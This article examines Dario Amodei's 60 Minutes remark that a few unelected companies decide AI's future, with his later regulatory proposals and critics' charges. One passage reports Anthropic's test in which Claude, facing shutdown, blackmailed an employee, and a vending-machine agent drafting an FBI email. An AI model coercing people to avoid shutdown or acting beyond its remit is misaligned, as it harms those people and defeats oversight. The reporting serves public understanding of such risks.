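# Dario Amodei on 60 Minutes: "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies deciding AI's future

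## What did Amodei say on 60 Minutes, and how was it reported?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, a San Francisco company that builds a family of AI models called Claude. On 16 November 2025, *60 Minutes*, the Sunday news magazine of the American network CBS, broadcast an interview in which he told the correspondent Anderson Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. When Cooper asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of rival OpenAI, Amodei said no one had. His concern applied to himself too, because Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier AI company, one of the few that build the most capable models.

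Before co-founding Anthropic, Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, according to Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, who introduced him at a council event. Before that he was a research scientist at Google Brain, an AI laboratory inside Google. He left OpenAI with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they started Anthropic in 2021, according to *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, CBS News' written account of the segment. Fortune (2023) reported that he left because he wanted to build a model people could trust more, and that Anthropic had already raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon. When Cooper visited, Anthropic was worth $183 billion and had more than 2,000 employees. Some 300,000 businesses used Claude, and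 businesses supplied about 80% of the company's revenue.

### The broadcast

The programme dealt mostly with what AI might do, and only at the end with who should decide about it. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's CEO spends so much time warning of AI's potential dangers* has a one-line summary that describes Amodei as warning about unregulated AI "while also racing against competitors" to build it.

Amodei began with jobs, saying that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment within five years. Video Highlight's *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, a machine-written summary of the CBS video, gives his unemployment figure as 10 to 20%. He expected the change to be broader and faster than with earlier technologies. He also hoped that AI systems working alongside the best scientists might fit a century of medical progress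 into five or ten years, curing most cancers and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

60 Minutes then covered a blackmail test in which Anthropic's researchers set Claude up as an assistant at an invented company, SummitBridge, and gave it control of an email account. Claude could learn from the emails that someone was about to shut it down, and that the one employee who could prevent this, "Kyle", was having an affair with a colleague. Claude wrote to Kyle and threatened to send evidence of the affair to the whole board unless he canceled the shutdown within five minutes. Joshua Batson, who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, told Cooper that his team had found patterns of activity in Claude at that moment that they identified as panic.

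Fortune (2025) had already covered a version of the test in May, when Anthropic published it in a safety report. Fortune explained that the researchers built the scenario so that the model had only two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail. The result therefore shows that the model would attempt blackmail when it had no other way to avoid replacement, but not how often Claude would do so in ordinary use. Anthropic told CBS that nearly all the popular models it tested from other companies had also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude stopped doing so after the company made changes.

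In a lighter experiment on the same worry about machines acting on their own, Claude, under the name Claudius, ran the vending machines in Anthropic's offices. It lost money, largely because employees kept talking it into discounts. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes an earlier simulation in which Claudius closed the business after ten days without a sale, noticed that a $2 fee was still coming out of its account, and drafted an email to the FBI's cybercrime division. The email was never sent. Logan Graham, who leads the team that stress-tests each new Claude, raised the concern more seriously, telling Cooper that an owner might want a model to build a billion-dollar company but would not want to wake up and find that it had locked the owner out.

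The most recent topic was the misuse of Claude. On Thursday 13 November, three days before the broadcast, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a hacking campaign by a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state. Smith (2025) reported in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’* that the company described the campaign as a large cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Some journalists were already suspicious of the timing and tone of such disclosures. Jones (2025) observed in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing* that in AI marketing "the more apocalyptic the better". Cooper asked Amodei about the charge of "safety theater", critics' name for displays of caution that serve a company's image but do little to reduce danger. Amodei replied that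 outsiders could already verify some of Anthropic's claims and that others would depend on the future.

In each of these cases, Anthropic had decided for itself what to test, what to publish and when to call the problem fixed. CBS then told viewers that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to conduct safety tests, so the companies and their leaders were largely policing themselves.

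This was an accurate, though narrow, description of federal law in November 2025. Laws on fraud, hacking and consumer protection applied to AI companies as they did to anyone else, but no federal law required companies to test models for dangerous abilities. Some in Washington also opposed regulation. Quartz noted in its report on the interview that Republicans had tried earlier that year to bar states from regulating AI, and that Amodei had criticised the attempt. The moratorium proposed in Congress would have lasted ten years. In October David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, had accused Amodei of "fear-mongering".

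### The exchange

Nearly everyone quotes Amodei's first line. He said he thought he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", and immediately added "by a few people". When Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He also said that this was "one reason why I've always advocated for responsible and thoughtful regulation" of the technology.

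The printed answer is slightly trimmed. CBS replayed the moment in a farewell video when Cooper left the programme. In Cockatoo's machine transcript of that video, *Anderson Cooper's emotional farewell to 60 Minutes after 20 years*, Amodei says "no one" three times, which makes him sound more emphatic but doesn't otherwise change the answer. The question "Why should people trust you?" comes immediately before the one about the election in the transcript, but that part of the video is a montage of clips from different interviews, so there is no good reason to think that Cooper asked Amodei the two questions together.

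It is harder to tell where the sentence about regulation belongs, because the published versions conflict. Fortune (2025), in its 17 November story, put it directly after "by a few people" and before Cooper's question, so the exchange ends with "No one". Video Highlight has the opposite order, with Congress first, then the unelected few, then regulation. *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Deeply Uncomfortable' With Unelected Tech Elites Shaping AI*, a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, reproduces Business Insider's text, which has the question directly after "by a few people" and leaves out regulation.

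The second order is more likely. Machine summaries often get names wrong (Video Highlight calls him "Amade"), but they generally follow the order of a recording, whereas reporters routinely join two parts of a speaker's answer. Video Highlight's *Artificial Intelligence in 2025*, which summarises a CBS compilation containing the same interview, also supports this order. It puts the call for regulation in the same sentence as a remark about tech billionaires, and the next item in the compilation is a profile of one, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey. The software seems to have merged the end of one segment with the start of the next, which would make the call for regulation the last thing Amodei said. However, both summaries come from the same tool, so the second adds little independent evidence.

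The order of these remarks affects their meaning. If Amodei had already called for regulation when Cooper asked who elected him, "No one" is a bare concession, and the viewer is left with it. If he called for regulation afterwards, that call is part of his answer, and the fact that nobody elected him is one reason to have rules. The second reading gives him a more complete argument, in which the case for regulation rests on the lack of a democratic mandate as well as his own unease.

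One machine-written summary also attributes the line "nobody has voted on this" to Amodei, but it was probably Cooper's. CBS News, Fortune, Business Insider and Quartz all quote Amodei on this point, and none of them attributes the line to him, though it would have been an obvious one to quote. The line also leads naturally to a question about elections. Video Highlight's account of this passage attributes the CBS narration, Cooper's questions and Amodei's replies to a single unnamed "speaker", which shows how the mistake could arise.

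Dario Amodei, not Daniela, almost certainly gave the programme's warning that AI companies must talk openly about dangers or repeat the mistakes of the tobacco and opioid industries. Video Highlight attributes the warning to "Amade", the name it uses for Dario throughout, and never mentions Daniela.

### How the quotation travelled

CBS was the first to alter the quotation. Its written account leaves out Cooper's question and the sentence about regulation, and adds two words in brackets, so that Amodei is uncomfortable with "these decisions [about AI]". It also moves the quotation to just after the forecast of job losses, where "these decisions" could mean almost any decisions about AI. On air, the remark followed the narration about Congress, and the phrase most naturally meant the decisions about safety that companies were making in the absence of a law.

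Quartz reused the bracketed quotation and introduced it by saying Amodei was uneasy about the influence of a small group of "tech giants". Fortune wrote of "the heads of big tech companies". Amodei had not named any such group. Readers usually take "big tech" to mean companies like Google, Amazon and Meta, so the phrase can make an admission about his own company sound like a complaint about larger ones. Fortune guarded against this by saying at the start that Amodei did not think he should be the one setting AI's guardrails.

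A headline writer at Business Insider came up with the phrase "unelected tech elites". Cooper had raised the idea of election, but neither he nor Amodei said "elites". The phrase fits what Amodei conceded, but it shifts the complaint from an arrangement in which a few firms decide to a class of people. The sentence about regulation was also dropped, which left Amodei's discomfort without his remedy. Slashdot's readers responded to the discomfort alone. One mocked him as "so uncomfortable with myself". Another asked whether he would really prefer "our Elected non-tech elites", and a long argument about plutocracy and the founding fathers followed.

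The libertarian magazine Reason changed his meaning more. *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), published three days after the broadcast, says Amodei favours regulation because he is "deeply uncomfortable" with the societal change that frontier AI companies are bringing about. On 60 Minutes, he was uncomfortable with a few companies deciding AI's future. Given his hopes for medicine, he seems to welcome the change but think the wrong people are in charge of it. Reason's version makes him sound afraid of the change itself, which fits the article's accusation of "doomerism".

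Other outlets skipped the exchange and focused on Amodei's forecast about work. Tech.co's *Anthropic CEO* led with his prediction that job losses would come faster than with earlier technologies. AllMind, which produces machine-written news summaries for investors, wrongly attributes the question "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" to Amodei himself. The blog Nexairi accused Amodei and his peers of deciding for themselves to expose the world to the risks of AI, a bet nobody had voted for.

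Anyone who goes by the date of Fortune's republished story may also place the remark three months too late. Fortune originally wrote that the interview "aired on Sunday", and Briefly's *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* preserves that wording in an excerpt. In February 2026 Fortune republished the story with the same quotations, but changed the broadcast date to "in November 2025" and added a note that a version had appeared on 17 November. The page at the old address is still dated 17 November 2025 but now has the changed wording too.

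The reissue also came out very close to the date of a separate remark, and the two are easy to misdate. On 24 February Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, on Kamath's podcast *WTF Is*, that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable with the amount of concentration of power" in AI, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". "Somewhat" is milder than the "deeply" he used on 60 Minutes, and the subject is a little different, since he was now talking about how chance had put a few people at the head of companies that may soon power much of the economy. The milder wording is weak evidence that his view had softened, because he said "at least somewhat" and told Kamath that he was repeating something he had said in public before.

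## What does Amodei want in place of decisions by a few companies?

Amodei wants private companies to keep building frontier AI, but under federal rules that would require outside testing of their models and let the government stop any model it judges too dangerous. In 2025 he asked for little more than disclosure, but by November 2026 he was proposing that the government be able to block a company from training a model.

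Like other frontier AI companies, Anthropic decides what to build, how fast to build it, how to test it and who may use it. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), published a month before the interview, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not build some products even if they made money. He added that it was the only frontier company to restrict sales to firms under Chinese control. A year later he put off training the next model from November to January, to allow time for better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Many people would approve of these choices, but Anthropic made them itself and could reverse them.

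### Disclosure first

In June 2025 Amodei argued in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In a passage that Fortune quotes, he wrote that AI was "advancing too head-spinningly fast" and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He wanted a federal transparency standard instead. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025), this would codify practices that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already followed voluntarily. Such a standard would stop a company from quietly dropping these practices, but the companies would still have chosen them.

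The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. In his October statement, Amodei said he had opposed it because it blocked the states "without offering a federal alternative", and that he still preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. Because Congress was slow, Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

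When Amodei told Cooper that he had always advocated regulation, the regulation he was backing mostly required companies to explain their decisions and gave nobody the power to overrule them.

He defended this caution in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real risks. Anthropic had the same problem with its own voluntary safety policy, where unimportant requirements could take 95% of the compliance effort. He argued that disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws later. This is a reasonable argument, but the approach meant that for several years the companies kept making the decisions and supplied much of the evidence about them.

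### Companies as a danger in themselves

Amodei had conceded on 60 Minutes that nobody elected the people in charge, and in "The Adolescence of Technology", the 20,000-word essay he published on 26 January 2026, he worried more specifically about what those people could do. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay worth reading more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei considered who might use powerful AI to seize power and, after several kinds of government, named AI companies, admitting that this was awkward for the head of one to say. They lack the legitimacy of a state, but they run large data centres, know their models best and reach millions of people every day. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance could control them, because it mainly protects shareholders.

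The next month he made his remark to Nikhil Kamath about power concentrating by accident. An interviewer has also asked him why the US government wouldn't simply take Anthropic over. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*, he replied that governments had built or helped build almost every earlier major technology, that AI was the first to come mainly from the private sector, and that he would not have chosen this.

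In the June essay, Amodei worried that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He cited the East India Company as a company that grew into something like a state, and warned that a government's army of autonomous drones would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. He therefore wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, an end to the government's bulk purchases of personal data, and a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's own.

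He proposed regulation and a stronger separation of powers for companies. One example he gave was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He said the industry should look for mechanisms that go further. Such a trust can restrain a chief executive, but it does little to address Cooper's question because the public doesn't elect its trustees.

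Bolt (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* that Amodei suggested joint governance rather than sole government control, and that he found it strange for a private company to be building AI. When Amodei returned to CBS on 13 September 2026, he told Jo Ling Kent that "We need to slow down", a line CBS News used to introduce the interview in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

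"Joint governance" could mean almost anything. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay Amodei published that weekend, gives some idea of what he had in mind. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult.
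- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Under this plan, the companies would help write their own limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The objection is strong against the September plan, because the only step that took effect immediately was a voluntary promise by Anthropic. It is weaker against Amodei's November proposal, in which he asked for the limits to be law.

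### The November 2026 outline

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out what Amodei called an early outline of legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his reason for wanting a law, which is that "no one should trust self-regulation" to deal with the whole danger. A single careless company could put everyone at risk, however careful the others were. This argument differs from the one on 60 Minutes. It would justify binding rules even if the public had elected every chief executive in the industry, and it doesn't by itself call for giving the public more say.

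The law would require a company to assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or to use a new one internally, but the company would still judge those risks itself. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the most important sensitive information with evaluators or regulators. Anthropic had long supported such assessments for models on sale. Extending them to internal use matters because a company can use a model for its own research well before selling it.

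**Outside testing** would take more control away from the company. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. Whether the testers are public or private is an important question to leave open, because a private tester may depend on the company for its income.

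**The power to block** is the only part of the outline that would let an official examine a particular model and block it. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of unsafe models, and only "in a narrow way", Leath (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*. By November, he would also let it block training and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable and officials followed a defined procedure that prevented arbitrary or secret decisions.

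The company would still choose what to build. In June, Amodei's example was the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. But the November wording gives the government an "ability to block", which could mean that a company may proceed unless an official objects. How much power this would move from companies to the government depends on how dangerous a model must be before an official can block it.

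Anthropic had already put one answer into a confidential draft bill, which it showed to members of Congress and Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a risk. The companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator could still go easy on a client it hoped to keep. The draft would also have overridden some state laws but, unlike the moratorium, would have put a federal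 rule in their place. This fits Amodei's old preference for a national standard.

Some of the angriest critics were people who had been asking for AI regulation. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic then said it would revise the text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

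Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft turned the company's June proposals into legislative language but did not include everything it wanted, because the ideas about pace were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company which circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The draft is therefore poor evidence of Amodei's own wishes, but it shows what his company was willing to put before Congress. The gap between the two is wide, since a training run whose dangers are months away might well pose an "unacceptable" risk without posing an "imminent" one.

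**Evaluators inside companies.** Every frontier company would have to let outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly an employee's access to its safety practices and risk controls. Anthropic has begun to do this. In September, Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would check whether the company kept its commitments and would report incidents. The company would lose some privacy but would still make its own decisions, unless a regulator acted on the evaluators' findings.

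Amodei suggests that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The law would set the length of the wait, and the company could meanwhile continue its research with older models. AI systems already do part of the work of developing their successors, and Amodei fears full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.

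That last freedom weakens the rule considerably. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might buy "even an extra year or two". The estimate depends on one speculative model of AI progress, but the reason the delay is short doesn't depend on the exact figures. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. It could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

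Amodei also wants legislation to moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across all companies. This is the least developed part of his outline, but it could transfer the most power, because someone would have to measure capabilities and decide how much progress is too much. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. To keep China from catching up during a slowdown, he would tighten export controls on chips and block remote access to data centres. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the industry needs to stop rather than slow down, like a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

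Together, these proposals would reduce companies' control over testing the most, and their control over speed to some extent. Companies would still choose what to build unless the government stepped in, and they would mostly still choose their customers, apart from the controls on China.

### What Congress has done

No federal law required safety tests at the time of the interview. A year later, Stanton described American AI legislation as "largely stalled" and said Republicans had done little to put legal limits on AI development. In December 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to revive the ban on state AI laws by adding it to the annual defence bill. President Trump then directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge such laws in court.

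Members of Congress have introduced bills, among them the FRONTIER Act. Amodei also named two export-control bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as pending in June 2026. The states have moved faster, with New York and Illinois following California in passing transparency laws that Anthropic supported. The White House has also gone some way towards Amodei's position, though without an act of Congress. He welcomed its executive order in June as an incremental step, and he says the Accord on Super Intelligence encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

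His November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). They may do better in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

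### Regulation, public ownership and a public vote

Regulation is the only way of taking these decisions away from a few companies that Amodei has clearly endorsed. Public ownership would go further, because the government would then direct the work itself. He has argued against giving governments sole control, which rules out full nationalisation but not a public stake in a company that others also own. His June essay includes ideas for sharing the money from AI, such as investment accounts for everyone and a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies, but these would not necessarily give people any say over what the companies build.

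In September, Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. He proposes ordinary institutions, in which voters elect a Congress, Congress writes the law and an agency applies it. His five principles don't include a direct public vote, and he doesn't propose a citizens' assembly. Fortune (2026) reported that in August he blamed the public's dislike of AI on "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry. If he is right, many people will distrust the agencies in his plan as well as the companies. Still, the plan would partly answer Cooper, because although nobody elected Amodei, voters would have elected the legislators who gave an agency the power to stop him.

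## Was the remark candid, hypocritical or self-interested?

Amodei's answer to Cooper was candid. He said without hedging that nobody had elected him, and he counted himself among the few people he was complaining about. The answer also suited Anthropic, which markets itself partly on being honest about AI's dangers. Self-interest is a weak objection to the main law Anthropic had backed by then, and a somewhat stronger one to its later proposals. The charge of hypocrisy is much harder to answer, because he keeps building up the power that he said made him uncomfortable.

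Some people gave him credit for the answer, though with reservations. In a Slashdot discussion on 17 November 2025, the day after the broadcast, one reader found it "a bit comforting that a rich tech CEO has such thoughts" but unsettling that they seemed new to him. Another thought Anthropic needed the government to step in because it could not beat its rivals on technical merit, but allowed that Amodei "might even be sincere". Someone replied that if AI could be wildly dangerous, government involvement might be the human race's only way through too. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended Anthropic, but Nolan (2025) reported his support in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* on 21 October, almost four weeks before the interview.

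An admission is usually more convincing when it hurts the speaker's interests, and this one hurt Amodei's less than it would have hurt most chief executives'. CBS News described Anthropic as a company that had centred its brand on safety and transparency, and in January 2026 Amodei told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability". Expressing worry on television doesn't harm that brand. He may have been sincere, but viewers can't tell from the answer alone.

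### Regulatory capture

The magazine Reason responded to the broadcast on 19 November 2025 by accusing Amodei of self-interest. It argued that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other rich incumbents, because they could afford to comply and new entrants could not. If so, Amodei was asking for regulatory capture, in which a firm or industry shapes rules to serve itself.

The best-known people to make this charge were responding to something other than this remark. On 11 June 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said, when asked about Amodei's job forecasts, that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this and had advocated a transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. On a podcast on 30 July, Amodei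 called the idea an "outrageous lie". Nvidia then criticised "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" in a statement reported on 1 August (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

David Sacks attacked Anthropic on 14 October in response to a post by Jack Clark, one of its co-founders. Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

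On 13 November, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut warned about the cyberattack in which hackers had used Claude, Common Dreams reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", and said they were using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

Reason's argument has a real basis, since a fixed compliance cost burdens a small firm more than a large one. But the article omits SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had endorsed in September. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains two thresholds, one for the computing used to train a model and one for the developer's annual revenue.

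| Developer | Main duties | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|
| No model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None as a frontier developer | None |
| A model above 10²⁶ operations, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers | None |
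| A model above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | All of these, and also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |

Small companies at the frontier therefore keep some duties, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out. Amodei was wrong when he wrote on X in August 2026 that SB 53 would "completely exempt" companies below the revenue line. Still, the basic report requires little more than a release date, the languages a model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, which most companies would publish anyway. Reason's argument still fails against this law because complying costs a small developer so little.

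In October 2025 Amodei had replied that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption, which is decent evidence that it wasn't trying to shut small firms out. He also said that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. That is true of startups that buy Claude, but those that train rival models are competitors.

A different version of the charge fits SB 53 better. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Compliance would therefore cost Anthropic little, and so would a fine. The maximum penalty of $1 million was about 75 minutes' revenue at the rate of $7 billion a year that Amodei reported in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the law a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, a California bill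 that the governor had vetoed the year before. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was ambivalent about that earlier bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis that covers events up to June 2026, found the same pattern elsewhere, with the most demanding state bills failing and modest ones that mirrored industry practice becoming law.

So the worry might be that large companies get rules that suit them. The pattern alone doesn't show that Anthropic caused this. Anthropic could have said nothing if it only wanted to avoid trouble, but it was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED, and it wanted the law to require more detail about testing and to let regulators update the rules.

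The charge gained some force in 2026, when Anthropic moved from disclosure to mandatory testing. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework set the compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (24 July 2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller objected that only rich companies could afford independent tests and that a ten-person startup could not handle complex compliance. But a startup that small is unlikely to train a model above the threshold. The rules would more likely hurt a mid-sized developer that has spent heavily on computing and hasn't yet earned much back.

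Amodei replied to this kind of criticism in his August post. He said Anthropic tried to design rules that slow the leading companies and help those catching up, for example by testing the most capable models more strictly than the rest. Whether challengers would gain depends on how much lighter their tests are, and an agency would decide that later.

Neither the revenue threshold nor lighter tests for challengers fully answers LeCun and Nvidia, who were defending open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Some of the companies that release these models, such as Meta, are enormous. SB 53 doesn't prohibit open models, but a government power to block releases might affect them more than closed ones, because a cautious official would know that a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, though he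 doubts they would spread power very far, since much of it would pass to whoever owned the most chips.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, saying Amodei's plans would create "a DMV for AI", with models held up waiting for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied on 18 August that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them, though he granted that big chains find compliance easier. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but it is a little generous, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model and regulation plays a smaller part in keeping newcomers out of AI.

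Amodei's warnings could be true even if his critics are right that Anthropic would profit from every rule he has proposed. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would give the same result whoever stood to gain from it. A motive is a good reason to check a claim against the evidence before accepting it. If a motive were enough to dismiss a claim, his critics' claims could be dismissed too, since Nvidia sells the chips whose export Anthropic wants to restrict, and LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away.

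Reason did better when it disputed the job forecast directly. It pointed out that quarterly job losses had been falling as a share of employment for 30 years. It also quoted Robert Atkinson, president of a technology think tank, who estimated that losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of ordinary job turnover. These arguments may fail, but unlike an account of Amodei's motives, they could show that he is wrong.

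### Safety theater

Amodei answered this charge by saying that people could check some of Anthropic's claims immediately and would have to wait for the rest. He also admitted that the company would sometimes be wrong. Reason called this equivocation. That seems unfair when applied to his forecasts, because nobody in 2025 could check what unemployment would be in 2030.

Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's claims, and the results haven't always been favorable to the company. In 2024 its security chief, Jason Clinton, wrote that a Claude model could find complex software vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan looked at the example and found that the model had apparently invented both the bug and the fix, according to The Stack. Clinton then said he had been writing for a general audience.

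Heelan could do this because Clinton had published the example. Anthropic's report on the Chinese hacking campaign gave outsiders much less to check. On 16 November, the day of the broadcast, a security specialist who writes as djnn complained that the report had no domain names, file hashes or other traces that would let people look for the same intruders on their own networks. The security firm Volexity had published such traces in an October report on another group that appeared to be using AI. The omission doesn't show that Anthropic made anything up, and a company may have reasons to withhold evidence, but readers had to rely on Anthropic's account.

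Amodei's answer to Cooper left out claims like this one, which are already true or false, so waiting won't settle them, and for which only Anthropic has the evidence. CBS viewers were similarly unable to check the company's statement that Claude stopped attempting blackmail after some changes. If there is any theater at Anthropic, it would be hardest to detect in such claims, and the outside evaluators Amodei later proposed are a sensible remedy. SB 53 also helps a little, since California can fine a large developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

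The charge also implies that the safety work does little to reduce danger, and nobody has shown that. CBS counted about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and economic effects, which is evidence of effort more than of results. There are also signs that the work is a burden on the company. In February 2026 Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety measures made this harder. The same month the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned, writing that both he and the company had found it hard to "let our values govern our actions". Sharma described pressure to set values aside, which is a serious problem but different from faking them.

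### Building what he warns about

In a 2026 interview, Oprah Winfrey asked Amodei the obvious follow-up to Cooper's question. She had asked Claude for a question, and it suggested that he explain to "the rest of us who didn't get a vote" why he was racing to build something so dangerous, according to Cockatoo's transcript. Amodei agreed that it was a good question and joked that nobody could call Claude soft on him.

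Some of his harshest critics share his fears about AI but say he helped start the race that led to the concentration of power he now regrets. The journalist Karen Hao writes in a book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach. He thought OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but delay their release to allow time to make them safe. When OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta pressed their employers for larger models of their own. Amodei then co-founded another competitor, so on this account he worked hard to reach the position that now makes him uncomfortable.

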